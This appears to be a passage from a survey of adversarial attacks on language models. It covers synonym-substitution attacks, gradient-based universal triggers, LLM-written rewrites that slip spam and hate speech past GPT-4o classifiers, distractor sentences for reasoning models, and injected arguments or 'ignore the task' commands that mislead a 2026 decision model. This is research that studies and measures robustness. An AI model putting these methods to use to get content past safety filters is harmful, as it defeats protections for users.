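TextFooler changed three or four words of a typical MR review. One review praises "a good film with a solid pedigree" both in front of and behind the camera. TextFooler turned "in front of" into "in newsweek of" and "camera" into "camcorder". BERT-Attack turned "good film" into "fair positive" and "camera" into "canvas". Changing fewer words does not guarantee that the original label is still correct. TAMPERS changed only "good", to "harmless", and its version reads best, but it is arguably the least fair test because calling a film harmless is hardly praise.

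### What people make of the altered texts

In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, which introduced TextFooler, people labelled 100 altered MR reviews and 100 altered SNLI pairs, mixed in with the originals. Their labels for the original and altered versions agreed for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the SNLI pairs. In the other 15% of SNLI pairs, people's labels changed too, so the model's new label may have been right. Some of these changes are probably ordinary disagreement, which Bowman and colleagues also found on unedited pairs.

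A test on Quora question pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions have the same meaning, gave a worse result. *AdvExpander* (2020), which introduces a rival attack, reports that people's accuracy on TextFooler's versions fell to 71.5%, mostly because of poor synonyms, such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer". *Elephant in the Room* (2020) also used human ratings and found TextFooler generally the best of the attacks it compared, and the only one whose paraphrases of Yelp reviews were not poor.

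I don't think these findings conflict.

One bad synonym rarely changes a review's label, because a review usually contains several clues to its verdict. But changing a single noun can change whether two questions match.

The task itself may also cause some of the awkwardness. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) compared texts from online workers, who tried to mislead a sentiment classifier by replacing words, with texts from TextFooler, a genetic search and two other attacks. Other workers judged the machine-made texts to be about as natural and grammatical as the human ones under similar constraints.

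The question judges are asked also matters. Morris and colleagues object to asking how "similar" two texts are, because people may call two sentences similar even when a one-word difference changes the meaning. They propose asking judges to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agree that the edit preserves the meaning. An edit passes only if its average rating reaches a threshold set in advance.

Human annotators filtered the test set of AdvGLUE, a 2021 benchmark covering several language tasks. They reviewed the output of automatic attacks so that examples whose correct label had changed could be left out. This makes the remaining examples more trustworthy, but it can't recover valid examples that the attacks never tried.

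### Why automatic filters miss bad replacements

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, traced the problem to the candidate words and the filters. They began with 4,140 news articles that PWWS had altered to mislead a BERT topic classifier, with a success rate of 57.25%. PWWS ignores which sense of a word the sentence uses. "Recommend" in "I highly recommend it" means to express a good opinion, and WordNet's synonym for that sense is "commend". But PWWS can also choose "urge", which WordNet lists for the sense in which a travel agent recommends staying at home.

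Of the 26,600 replacements, 20.2% were synonyms for the original word in the sense the article used, and 75.4% were synonyms for it in a different sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word. Each article had about six replacements. If the errors were independent, fewer than one in 10,000 articles with six replacements would have synonyms in the right sense for all six.

The 75.4% may be somewhat too high, because a program assigned each word's sense, and its mistakes could count good synonyms as bad. A wrong sense also doesn't always change the label, since a report on a football match is still about sport whichever verb it uses. Even so, most of the words PWWS substitutes are not synonyms of the originals in context.

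The other sources of candidates did no better. Chiang and Lee compiled lists of 30 candidates for words that TextFooler had replaced. On average, lists from a counter-fitted table contained 0.22 synonyms that fit the word's sense, and lists from BERT's predictions contained at most 0.14. The great majority of candidates were not synonyms, antonyms or forms of the original word.

Everything then depends on the filters, which Chiang and Lee tested separately:

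- Word-vector similarity separated right-sense from wrong-sense synonyms with a score of 0.627, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It rated other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", as closer than true synonyms.
- The sentence encoder gave antonyms about the same similarity as synonyms. After up to ten replacements with random common words, similarity was still roughly above 0.80, while attacks often set their threshold at 0.85 or lower.
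- A grammar checker found an average of 0.97 errors in texts where Chiang and Lee had deliberately put 4.37 verbs into the wrong form.

These weaknesses compound each other in a stricter version of TextFooler that Morris and colleagues built with higher similarity thresholds and this same grammar checker. Chiang and Lee found that this version often just puts verbs into the wrong form. Higher thresholds favour such edits, and the grammar checker misses most of them.

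### Counting only the valid changes

Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 pairs correctly and an attack changes its answer on 800 of them. The table shows how many of those 800 still count under stricter standards. The second and third rows use the human results for SNLI and the Quora questions, and the pass rate in the last row is invented.

| Standard | Valid successes | Success rate | Accuracy under attack |
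|---|---|---|---|
| Any changed answer | 800 | 89% | 10% |
| People keep the label in 85% of cases | 680 | 76% | 22% |
| People keep the label in 71.5% of cases | 572 | 64% | 33% |
| Label, meaning and grammar all survive in 30% | 240 | 27% | 66% |

The model and the attack are the same in every row. The lower figures also overstate the model's robustness, because the search stopped at its first success, even if that edit was invalid, and did not look for a valid one. It is better to rerun the search with the stricter standard built in, provided that the filters can enforce it.

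One objection to throwing out ungrammatical examples is that a real attacker has no reason to care about grammar. A spammer needs the reader to understand the offer and the filter to miss it, and clumsy spelling doesn't prevent either. Throwing out these examples therefore hides a real weakness in a spam filter. The attacker does still need part of the meaning to survive, because the message must work as spam. The objection is weaker for NLI, where the purpose is usually to find out whether a model understands ordinary sentences, and an error on "correcting a transport" is poor evidence about that.

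### Attacks written by language models

Searches like TextFooler's need label probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) instead uses language models to rewrite the whole text, and needs only the target's answer. In its Dynamic Deceptor (DyDec), one model explains why the target gave its label, a second turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth scores the rewrite's similarity to the original. If the rewrite fails, the results are used in another round, up to eight in all. Static Deceptor (StaDec) leaves out the first two roles and costs about a fifth as much on GPT-4o.

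The DyDec and StaDec attacks were tested on getting spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news past GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. Against GPT-4o, DyDec succeeded on between 47% and 97% of texts, depending on the dataset, and StaDec on between 25% and 92%. PromptAttack, an earlier method that asks a language model for typos, synonyms or paraphrases without the feedback that DyDec and StaDec use, succeeded on at most 1.2% of texts in any dataset against either model.

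The contrast is striking, but a language model judged the similarity. Sultana and colleagues read the results and found that the rewritten hate speech and toxic comments seemed less aggressive. Spam often lost its links and phone numbers, and some fake news gained invented scenarios. When Llama was the judge, many StaDec texts were short fragments of the original but still received high similarity scores.

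A classifier that accepts a toned-down insult may be right. Successful DyDec rewrites of hate speech also got past a separate hate-speech classifier 100% of the time. Sultana and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack transfers well between models, but the rewrites may also have passed because they were no longer hateful. For spam, they point out that an attacker could put the links back by hand, but the filter might then catch the message, since the links may be part of what it detects.

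### Edits that lower one model's score

Small edits can also distort comparisons between models. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) edited 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. They constrained existing attacks so that the target model must answer the edited question wrongly while two other models answer it correctly. Word replacements aimed at Mistral-7B lowered its accuracy from 0.59 to 0.46, while Qwen2-7B stayed at 0.74 and Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.69 to 0.71.

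The constraint selects edits by the same outcome the experiment measures, so it is unsurprising that the other models' scores changed little. The result does show that enough such edits exist to matter. Even without the constraint, an attack on Qwen2-7B lowered its score from 0.74 to 0.52 and Llama's only to 0.60, which reversed their order. Only automatic filters checked whether the edits preserved meaning, and Dubrovsky and colleagues noticed out-of-place words such as "altitude" in technical questions. Some edits may therefore have made the questions worse instead of exposing a weakness in the target model.

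### Decision models in 2026

Two benchmarks from 2026 tested classic edits on Jev, a model that TypeSafe introduced in September of that year. Given a text and a question, Jev returns a probability, one of several options, or a score. It works much like a classifier whose labels the user writes at the time of use. Websites and software agents use such models to route requests or block unsafe ones, so attackers have a practical reason to mislead the models.

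*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from 862 questions and attacked only those that Jev answered correctly. It also resent the unedited questions, and Jev got 0.17% of these repeats wrong, so random variation explains very little of the attacks' success. Language models reviewed the edited questions and removed those whose correct answer seemed to have changed. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had two language models answer each edited question without seeing the reference answer, and counted an edit as valid only if both answers matched the reference. The table shows attack success rates on the same version of Jev. SST-2 is a set of film-review sentences, and Charmer and DeepWordBug are character-level attacks.

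| Study | Edits | Before checks | After checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JevAdvBench | Characters | 41.2% | 24.1% |
| JevAdvBench | Words | 27.5% | 9.1% |
| JevAdvBench | Sentence paraphrases | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| DecisionRobust, SST-2 | Charmer | 94.9% | 59.2% |
| DecisionRobust, SST-2 | TextFooler | 30.6% | 12.2% |
| DecisionRobust, MMLU | Charmer | 95.1% | 28.4% |
| DecisionRobust, MMLU | DeepWordBug | 52.9% | 11.8% |
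| DecisionRobust, MMLU | TextFooler | 83.8% | 6.9% |

Character edits pass the checks more often than word edits do. A reader can usually recover the original word from a misspelling, but not from a wrong synonym. On MMLU, TextFooler changes more answers than DeepWordBug but has fewer valid successes.

Hu and colleagues conclude that small edits barely affect Jev. That is fair for word edits and paraphrases but less so for character edits, where the attack succeeded on almost a quarter of questions. A typical success took 578 queries. Charmer had much higher success rates but used an average of 5,756 queries per question, compared with 329 for TextFooler. Limiting repeated queries would make such searches harder.

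Adding an argument changed Jev's decisions far more often than rewording did. One customer asks how many disposable virtual cards they can make per day, and Jev correctly decides that an answer must state a limit. When Hu and colleagues appended a flawed argument that the number of cards depends on the account balance, Jev chose "balance" with a confidence of at least 0.96. Such arguments changed 77.2% of correct decisions, and direct commands to ignore the task changed 92.0%. The errors also had higher confidence. Services often act automatically only when confidence is above a threshold such as 0.8. Among decisions with confidence above 0.8, 0.9% were wrong after word edits, 10.0% after character edits and 81.6% after flawed arguments.

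In DecisionRobust, at least one attack succeeded on 69.7% of the questions that Jev had answered correctly, and the checks reduced this to 36.6%. This figure is higher than the JevAdvBench rates for character, word and sentence edits partly because only one of several attacks has to work on each question. Ordinary rewording does not explain it, since four independent paraphrases of each SST-2 text produced valid errors on 1.0% of questions, compared with 70.4% for the combined attacks.

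Both sets of checks can bias the results. In JevAdvBench, only edits that had misled some model went through the stricter second review. Invalid edits that misled no model could stay in the count, which lowers the success rate. The reviewing models were also unreliable. On a sample of 52 edits, the first review agreed with another language model's labels 75% of the time, little more than expected by chance. In DecisionRobust, a valid edit fails the check if it also misleads one of the checking models. On hard MMLU questions, a checking model may also get the answer wrong regardless of the edit. The drop from 83.8% to 6.9% therefore probably exaggerates how many of TextFooler's edits were invalid.

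Lan and colleagues chose edits that had misled several models, and human reviewers made the final decision on each, leaving 141. On these, OpenAI's decision model fell from 91.4% to 77.9% accuracy and Perplexity's 27-billion-parameter model from 94.3% to 75.9%, although neither was used to choose the edits. Because the selection favoured damaging edits, these losses can't be read as typical error rates, but they are good evidence that some edits acceptable to a human reader still mislead models released in 2026.

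## Using gradients to find triggers that work on many inputs

A search like TextFooler's starts over for each text and needs many queries each time. An attacker with white-box access can instead use gradients to estimate the effect of thousands of replacements at once. This also makes it practical to search for a universal trigger, a fixed token sequence that causes a chosen error when added to many inputs. Once the trigger is found, anyone can add it to a text without needing gradients.

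### Estimating the effect of a replacement

A text attack has to replace one token's stored vector with another's. An image attack can change every pixel slightly in the direction the gradient indicates, but changing a token's vector this way would usually produce a vector that matches no actual token.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use the gradient to rank the possible jumps. Let $e$ be the vector of the current token, $e'$ the vector of a candidate, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, a number that is large when the model gives a particular label a low probability. Near $e$, the loss is roughly a straight-line function of the vector:

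$$\mathcal{L}(e') \approx \mathcal{L}(e) + (e' - e) \cdot \nabla_{e} \mathcal{L}.$$

The term $\mathcal{L}(e)$ is the same for every candidate. An attacker who wants a low loss can therefore ignore it and choose, from the set $\mathcal{V}$ of all token vectors,

$$\arg\min_{e' \in \mathcal{V}} \; (e' - e) \cdot \nabla_{e} \mathcal{L}.$$

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers each, the current token is at $(0, 0)$ and the gradient there is $(2, -1)$. Three candidates are available:

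- $(-1, 0)$ gives $-1 \times 2 + 0 \times (-1) = -2$.
- $(0, 1)$ gives $0 \times 2 + 1 \times (-1) = -1$.
- $(1, 1)$ gives $1 \times 2 + 1 \times (-1) = 1$.

The program picks $(-1, 0)$, which should lower the loss by about 2. Here the loss is for the wrong label the attacker wants. Ebrahimi and colleagues instead use the loss for the correct label and look for the largest increase, but the arithmetic is the same.

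With a text of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, there are about 600,000 possible single-token replacements, and testing each one exactly would require a separate run of the model. The linear estimate requires only one forward pass, one backward pass, and many fast multiplications. It is less reliable for tokens whose embeddings are far from $e$, so many programs use it to choose a shortlist of replacements, then run the model on each of those.

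Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a classifier that reads news stories character by character and assigns each one of four topics. Their program could change up to 10% of a story's characters, but could not turn one known word into another. It misled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories, even counting only errors made with a confidence of at least 0.9. In one story, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the label from World, with 57% confidence, to Sci/Tech, with 95% confidence. Human readers' median accuracy fell only from 87.49% on the original stories to 85.71% on the altered ones.

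Replacing whole words was much harder. A gradient speeds up the search, but it can't help when a word has no good synonym. To keep the meaning, Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to have a similar vector and the same part of speech as the original word, and they did not replace function words. With at most two replacements per review, they found valid-looking examples for 41 film reviews, or 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

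### Searching for one trigger

Adding words avoids the need for synonyms. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, look for a sequence $t$ that works on average across a dataset $D$:

$$\arg\min_{t} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D} \left[ \mathcal{L}\big(\tilde{y}, f(t; x)\big) \right].$$

Here $t; x$ is the input $x$ with the trigger in front, $f$ is the model, $\tilde{y}$ is the wrong answer the attacker wants, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. The search goes as follows:

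1. The attacker chooses a length and starts with a filler such as "the the the".
2. The program puts this in front of a batch of examples, runs the model, and averages the gradient at each trigger position over the batch.
3. For each position, it ranks the whole vocabulary with the HotFlip estimate and keeps the best candidates, 40 of them for NLI.
4. It runs the model with those candidates and keeps the version with the lowest loss on the batch. For harder tasks it keeps several versions, as in beam search.
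5. It moves to another batch and repeats until the trigger settles.

Averaging makes the result universal, because a word that misleads the model on one text but not on others gets a poor score.

For film reviews, Wallace and colleagues excluded opinion words from the triggers, since putting "amazing" in front of a bad review would be a poor test. The search found the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding it to the start of positive reviews reduced accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. They built the triggers on one set of examples and measured them on another, so the triggers' success can't be due to fitting them to the test texts. They also found that a trigger could steer the content of GPT-2's output.

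### One word in front of a hypothesis

For NLI, Wallace and colleagues added a single word to the start of each SNLI hypothesis. They searched for words using gradients from two networks, ESIM and a decomposable attention model (DA), and kept a third, DA-ELMo, out of the search. DA-ELMo has the DA design but takes its word vectors from ELMo, a network that computes them from the surrounding sentence. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

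| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.49 | 89.46 | 90.88 |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Entailment | championship | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Neutral | none | 84.62 | 79.71 | 83.04 |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.53 | 8.45 | 13.61 |
| Contradiction | none | 86.31 | 84.80 | 85.17 |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.31 | 70.93 | 60.67 |

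The trigger word "Nobody" lowered ESIM's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.49% to 0.03%, and it worked almost as well on DA-ELMo. Triggers were much less effective on contradiction pairs, where the five best lowered accuracy by an average of 8 points on ESIM and by 18 and 19 points on the other two models.

Some of these answers may not be errors. "Nobody there are animals outdoors" isn't English, and a reader who tries to make sense of it may well take "nobody" as a denial, which would make contradiction a reasonable answer. "Championship" denies nothing, and with it DA answered neutral on 98.40% of entailment pairs. A strict reader could defend that answer too, because the premise never mentions a championship. Wallace and colleagues did not ask people to label the altered pairs. Most people would probably ignore a stray word, but it is safer to treat the near-zero accuracies as a measure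 of how strongly one word affects the model's answers than as a count of clear mistakes.

### Words that predict the label

The triggers are useful for finding out what the models learned. Wallace and colleagues compared them with the words that go with each label in SNLI, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{P(\text{word}, \text{label})}{P(\text{word}) \, P(\text{label})}.$$

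If a third of pairs are contradictions and a word occurs in 1% of hypotheses, we would expect 0.33% of pairs to be contradictions containing that word by chance. If the real figure is 0.9%, the ratio of real to expected is 2.7, and the PMI, which is the natural logarithm of that ratio, is about 1. A PMI of zero means the word gives no information about the label.

Of all the words in SNLI, "nobody" has the highest PMI with contradiction. "Sleeping" and "cats" are both in the top 0.01%. The likely reason is how people wrote the hypotheses. An easy way to write a false statement about a photograph is to deny that anyone is in it, to put the people to sleep, or to turn the dog into a cat. (The same habits let a classifier guess many labels from the hypothesis alone.)

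This comparison shows only that the triggers and the associated words overlap. Wallace and colleagues then took high-PMI words for contradiction from the dataset and added them to entailment pairs. DA's accuracy fell to 2.26% with "no" and 1.45% with "tv". This is stronger evidence that the models use the associations, because the words were chosen without gradients. It also means that someone with the training data can attack these models without access to them.

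Some triggers, such as "conspicuous" for entailment, have a low PMI with their target label. Most of these exceptions target entailment, and triggers for entailment seldom worked. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. A fixed trigger can't repeat the words of premises it wasn't written for. The wrong answers on contradiction pairs are consistent with this. Putting "joyously" in front raised DA's neutral answers from 10.10% to 29.04% and lowered its entailment answers from 5.10% to 0.03%.

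### Planting an answer in a passage

For SQuAD, Wallace and colleagues chose a false answer for each type of question, such as "new york" for "where" and "january 2014" for "when". They then searched for words to put around that answer and added the resulting trigger to the start of every passage with a question of that type. An attempt succeeded only if the model returned exactly the planted answer. The search used BiDAF, one of the networks that Jia and Liang had attacked. They tested transfer on three other models: QANet (which has a different design), a BiDAF with ELMo vectors, and a BiDAF that also takes characters as input. Each cell below gives the success rate in per cent with the full trigger, followed by the rate with the planted answer alone.

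| Question | BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF, ELMo | BiDAF, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6 / 0.6 | 14.2 / 3.2 | 49.7 / 12.9 | 20.6 / 0.0 |
| Who | 48.3 / 13.8 | 21.9 / 14.5 | 4.2 / 1.0 | 15.4 / 10.4 |
| When | 44.0 / 28.6 | 20.8 / 19.2 | 31.4 / 26.5 | 18.0 / 7.7 |
| Where | 46.7 / 16.9 | 9.4 / 5.4 | 5.9 / 0.6 | 9.4 / 0.2 |

The triggers transfer unevenly, and judging how well they transfer requires comparing the full trigger with the target answer alone. For "when" questions on QANet, a bare date succeeds 19.2% of the time and the full trigger 20.8%, so the words that the search found add almost nothing. For "why" questions, those words account for most of the effect on every model.

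Searching with two copies of BiDAF instead of one helped only in some cases. On the ELMo model, success on "where" questions rose from 5.9% to 30.7%, but success on "when" questions fell from 31.4% to 24.8%. Wallace and colleagues raised success on "why" questions with the ELMo model to 72.9% by deleting words from the trigger, but they queried that model to see which deletions helped, so the attack was no longer a pure transfer.

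Word associations explain less here than in SNLI. "Because" is the word most associated with the position before the answer to a "why" question, and the "why" trigger contains it. But when Wallace and colleagues built triggers entirely from such words, the best ones did only slightly better overall than the planted answer alone.

Matching the type of answer explains more. When every question was cut down to its question word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?", BiDAF returned the planted answer every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96% of the time for "why". These results show which span the model selects when it has only the answer type to go on. They don't count as errors, because a bare "when?" has no correct answer. With the full question, the remaining words prevented that choice in more than half of cases.

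### Triggers that read more naturally

A filter could easily catch "zoning tapping fiennes" because its words occur an average of 14 times in the training data, compared with 6,700 for the words of ordinary reviews. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, made the trigger more fluent and got round the problem of discrete tokens by using a text generator that turns a vector of random numbers into a phrase. Those numbers are continuous, so their program can adjust them slightly, as it could with pixels, and the generator then turns them into words. The program keeps the vector close to its starting point because the generator produces poor text from unusual vectors. It runs from 256 starting points and picks a phrase that lowers accuracy and has a high probability under GPT-2.

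Adding one of the new eight-word triggers cut ESIM's accuracy from 89.76% to zero on entailment pairs and from 79.83% to 26.78% on contradiction pairs. Triggers of the same length from the method of Wallace and colleagues cut accuracy on contradiction pairs slightly further, to 23.02%. When people compared the two kinds directly, they judged the new triggers more natural 77.78% of the time. They accepted 44.27% of texts with a new trigger as natural, compared with 22.84% of texts with an older one and 83.11% of unaltered texts.

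Fluent triggers raise more doubt about whether the original labels are still correct. One of the triggers for neutral pairs is "the man drowned in hospital and died in". A reader can ignore a stray "championship", but this phrase adds a claim to the hypothesis, and if the premise shows the man alive, contradiction is the right label. Participants in the human study judged whether the texts seemed natural, not which label was correct. The results on film reviews are easier to accept because a few odd words rarely change a reviewer's verdict. One trigger lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 82.57% to 8.55%.

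### Irrelevant sentences and reasoning models

Attackers can also find universal triggers without gradients. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that would mislead reasoning models on any mathematics problem. Their method, CatAttack, needs only black-box access. GPT-4o proposes an addition to a problem, the target answers, another model checks the answer, and GPT-4o tries again, up to 20 times. Because reasoning models are slow and expensive to query, the researchers ran the search on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model from the same family as the real target, DeepSeek R1.

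The search misled V3 on 574 of the 1,618 problems it attacked. R1 also answered 114 of the altered problems incorrectly. People then checked these 114 and found that only 60% still had their original meaning, and that R1 was really wrong on about 80% of those, which leaves roughly 55 valid successes.

From these, Rajeev and colleagues chose three sentences that don't depend on the problem and tested them on 225 new problems. The sentences were a reminder to save at least 20% of one's earnings, the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" In the March 2025 version of the paper, R1's error rate was 1.5% with no added sentence and 4.5% when a problem counted as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. A smaller model trained on R1's outputs reached 8.0%, 2.83 times its normal rate.

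The threefold rise is weaker evidence than it seems because, as with ADDSENT, it is based on the worst result across several versions of each item. If R1 made independent errors on 1.5% of attempts, it would make at least one error in three attempts at an unaltered problem $1 - 0.985^3$, or 4.4%, of the time. Real errors cluster on hard problems, so this rate would probably be lower, but a fair comparison would still give R1 three attempts at each unaltered problem. The numbers are also small, since 1.5% of 225 problems is between three and four.

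The results for single sentences don't have this problem. The question about 175 doubled R1's error rate, and the savings advice multiplied it by 1.7. The cat sentence raised the smaller model's error rate by 24% but left R1's unchanged, although the abstract by Rajeev and colleagues gives it as an example of one that more than doubles the chance of an error.

The two sentences that worked on R1 are also the closest to being relevant. The question about 175 is a false hint. In one geometry problem, R1 reached a contradiction and settled on 175 because, according to its output, the problem suggested an answer near there. The model can also treat the savings advice as part of the problem. In one problem, a shopkeeper named Kim must earn back \$25,000 in ten months with expenses of \$1,500 a month, so she needs monthly revenue of \$4,000. With the advice added, the model answered \$4,625, which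 is what Kim would need if she saved a fifth of her profit and used the rest to earn back the \$25,000.

The additions also made answers longer. Answers more than doubled in length in 16.2% of cases for R1 and 9.9% for OpenAI's o1. Some of this may be ordinary variation, since a reasoning model's answers to the same prompt differ in length between runs.

### Searched edits and ordinary ones

A gradient search gives evidence about a model's worst-case behaviour, but not about how often the model fails on unoptimised text. Two studies from September 2026 compared worst-case behaviour with this failure rate.

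Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, tested small models on GSM8K problems. Two of the models write out their reasoning, and the others are latent reasoning models, which pass a few vectors from step to step instead of words. For each problem, Chen and colleagues used gradients to search for five tokens that would cause a wrong answer when placed in front of it. They also tried 30 plain facts containing numbers, such as "April has 30 days". The table shows original accuracy, then the share of it that remained with the facts, on average, and with the searched tokens.

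| Model | Original accuracy | Remaining, average fact | Remaining, searched tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (written) | 40.7% | 73% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (written) | 77.3% | 86% | 79% |
| CODI (latent) | 56.0% | 64% | 7% |
| CoLaR (latent) | 27.3% | 32% | 1% |

CODI is built on Llama-3.2-1B. The two models differ by nine points with the plain facts, which doesn't predict the 55-point difference under the search. Part of that larger difference may come from the attack, because gradients don't pass easily through a series of written words, so the search may be weaker on models that write out their steps. The average over plain facts also isn't a rate for everyday use, because Chen and colleagues chose facts with numbers, which they expected to distract, and few users open a question with such a fact.

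Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, tested whether HotFlip's edits do more harm than random ones in the same places. They took 300 passages from Wikipedia, picked 5% or 30% of the token positions at random, and used a gradient search to find the replacements that made the passage least probable for the model. For each edit the search kept, they put a random token at the same position in a control passage. The two versions therefore had the same number of edits in the same positions and differed only in the replacement tokens.

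On the smallest GPT-2, the typical probability per token (the geometric mean) was about 1 in 50 for the original passages. At 30% replacement, it fell to about 1 in 5,000 with random replacements and 1 in 62,000 with HotFlip's. HotFlip was designed to lower this probability, so its effect on the text the model went on to generate is more informative. On a scale where 0 means identical output, that text changed by an average of 0.57 with random replacements and 0.64 with HotFlip's at 30%, and by 0.18 and 0.25 at 5%. All six models in the study, four versions of GPT-2 and two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, showed the same pattern.

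The study also shows how rough the gradient estimate is. Chan and colleagues normally tested the 50 best candidates for each position on the model. The average loss at 30% was 8.91 when they used only the top candidate, 11.65 with a shortlist of 100, and 8.52 with the random edits in the main experiment. The program kept a replacement only if it raised the loss, so it probably made fewer edits with one candidate. Even so, most of the attack's strength came from testing the candidates rather than from the ranking alone.

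Chan and colleagues then compared the vectors inside the smallest GPT-2 for original passages and versions with 30% of the tokens replaced. They used centered kernel alignment to measure how similarly a layer arranges the tokens relative to one another in the two versions. HotFlip's edits changed this arrangement more than random edits did, and caused a larger rise in the estimated number of independent directions in which the vectors vary. The edits therefore disturb the processing inside the network as well as the output, but these measures don't identify which part of the network is responsible. Passages altered this much are also hard for people to read, so the experiment doesn't show the model failing where a person would succeed.

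Ordinary typing errors can change a model's output more than edits chosen using gradients. When Chan and colleagues replaced 5% of characters with those on neighbouring keys, the smallest GPT-2's output changed by 0.51, about twice as much as when HotFlip edited 5% of tokens. But the typing errors affected many more words, since at that rate a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing at least one error.

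## Test sets written to expose shortcuts in inference

Putting "nobody" in front of a hypothesis misleads models trained on SNLI because the word is a strong sign of contradiction in that dataset. Such a pattern, called a dataset artifact, predicts the label without the reasoning that the task should require. Ordinary test scores don't reveal whether a model relies on artifacts, because the same kind of workers wrote the training and test items from the same instructions, and both sets contain the same patterns. Several research groups therefore wrote test items on which the likely shortcuts fail.

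### Guessing the label without the premise

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) measured how well the hypothesis alone predicts the label. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses without the premises.

| Test set | Always the most common label | Hypothesis only |
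|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, genres seen in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The cues come from the easiest ways to write each kind of hypothesis. For entailed hypotheses, which must be true, workers replaced "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "at least" or "some". For neutral ones, they added details that the premise leaves open, such as "tall", "sad" or a reason beginning with "because". For contradictions, they used negations such as "nobody" and "no". SNLI's instructions probably encouraged some of this. In their example about two dogs in a field, the entailed sentence mentions "animals outdoors", and the neutral one has puppies running "to catch a stick".

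Each of the five words most strongly tied to contradiction in SNLI occurs in at most 3.2% of contradictions, so no single word accounts for much of the effect. Length is also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer, probably because workers often just deleted words from the premise. The problem extends beyond these two datasets. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a parallel study by Adam Poliak and colleagues, in which hypothesis-only models beat always guessing the most common label on six of ten NLI datasets.

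To test whether full models also guess labels this way, Gururangan and colleagues called an item easy if fastText had labelled it correctly and hard if it had not. The best of the three full models they tested scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. They conclude that the models rely heavily on artifacts. But the hard items may also be harder in other ways. And since fastText scores zero on them by definition, a model that gets 72.7% of them right must also be getting a good deal of information from the premise.

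Deleting the easy items from the training data would not solve the problem. With every contradiction containing "no" removed, the word would appear mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and become a cue for those labels instead.

### HANS and its three heuristics

A model can also use a shortcut that involves both sentences. A premise often entails a hypothesis made from its own words, so a model could do well by assuming that it always does. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, distinguished three versions of this assumption:

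- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any hypothesis whose words all appear in it.
- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its own words.
- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause.

Every constituent is also a subsequence, and every subsequence has full lexical overlap. All three assumptions are often right:

| Heuristic | Gives the right answer | Gives the wrong answer |
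|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran → The actor slept | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

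Training on MultiNLI does little to discourage shortcuts. Its training set has 2,158 pairs that fit the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A model could handle those 133 by learning a separate shortcut about negation.

A program generated the test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), from templates. Each heuristic has five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and the program filled in each template 1,000 times, making 30,000 pairs. In one template, the premise is "The $N_1$ $P$ the $N_2$ $V$" and the hypothesis is "The $N_2$ $V$", where $N$ is a noun, $P$ a preposition and $V$ a verb. One resulting pair is "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran".

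Templates allow close control over the wording. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either direction, because otherwise a model could reject "The book read the student" without looking at the premise. For templates that depend on a verb's grammar, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in each relevant construction in MultiNLI's training set. They also merged contradiction and neutral into one label, non-entailment, because the line between the two was often unclear. With two labels, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

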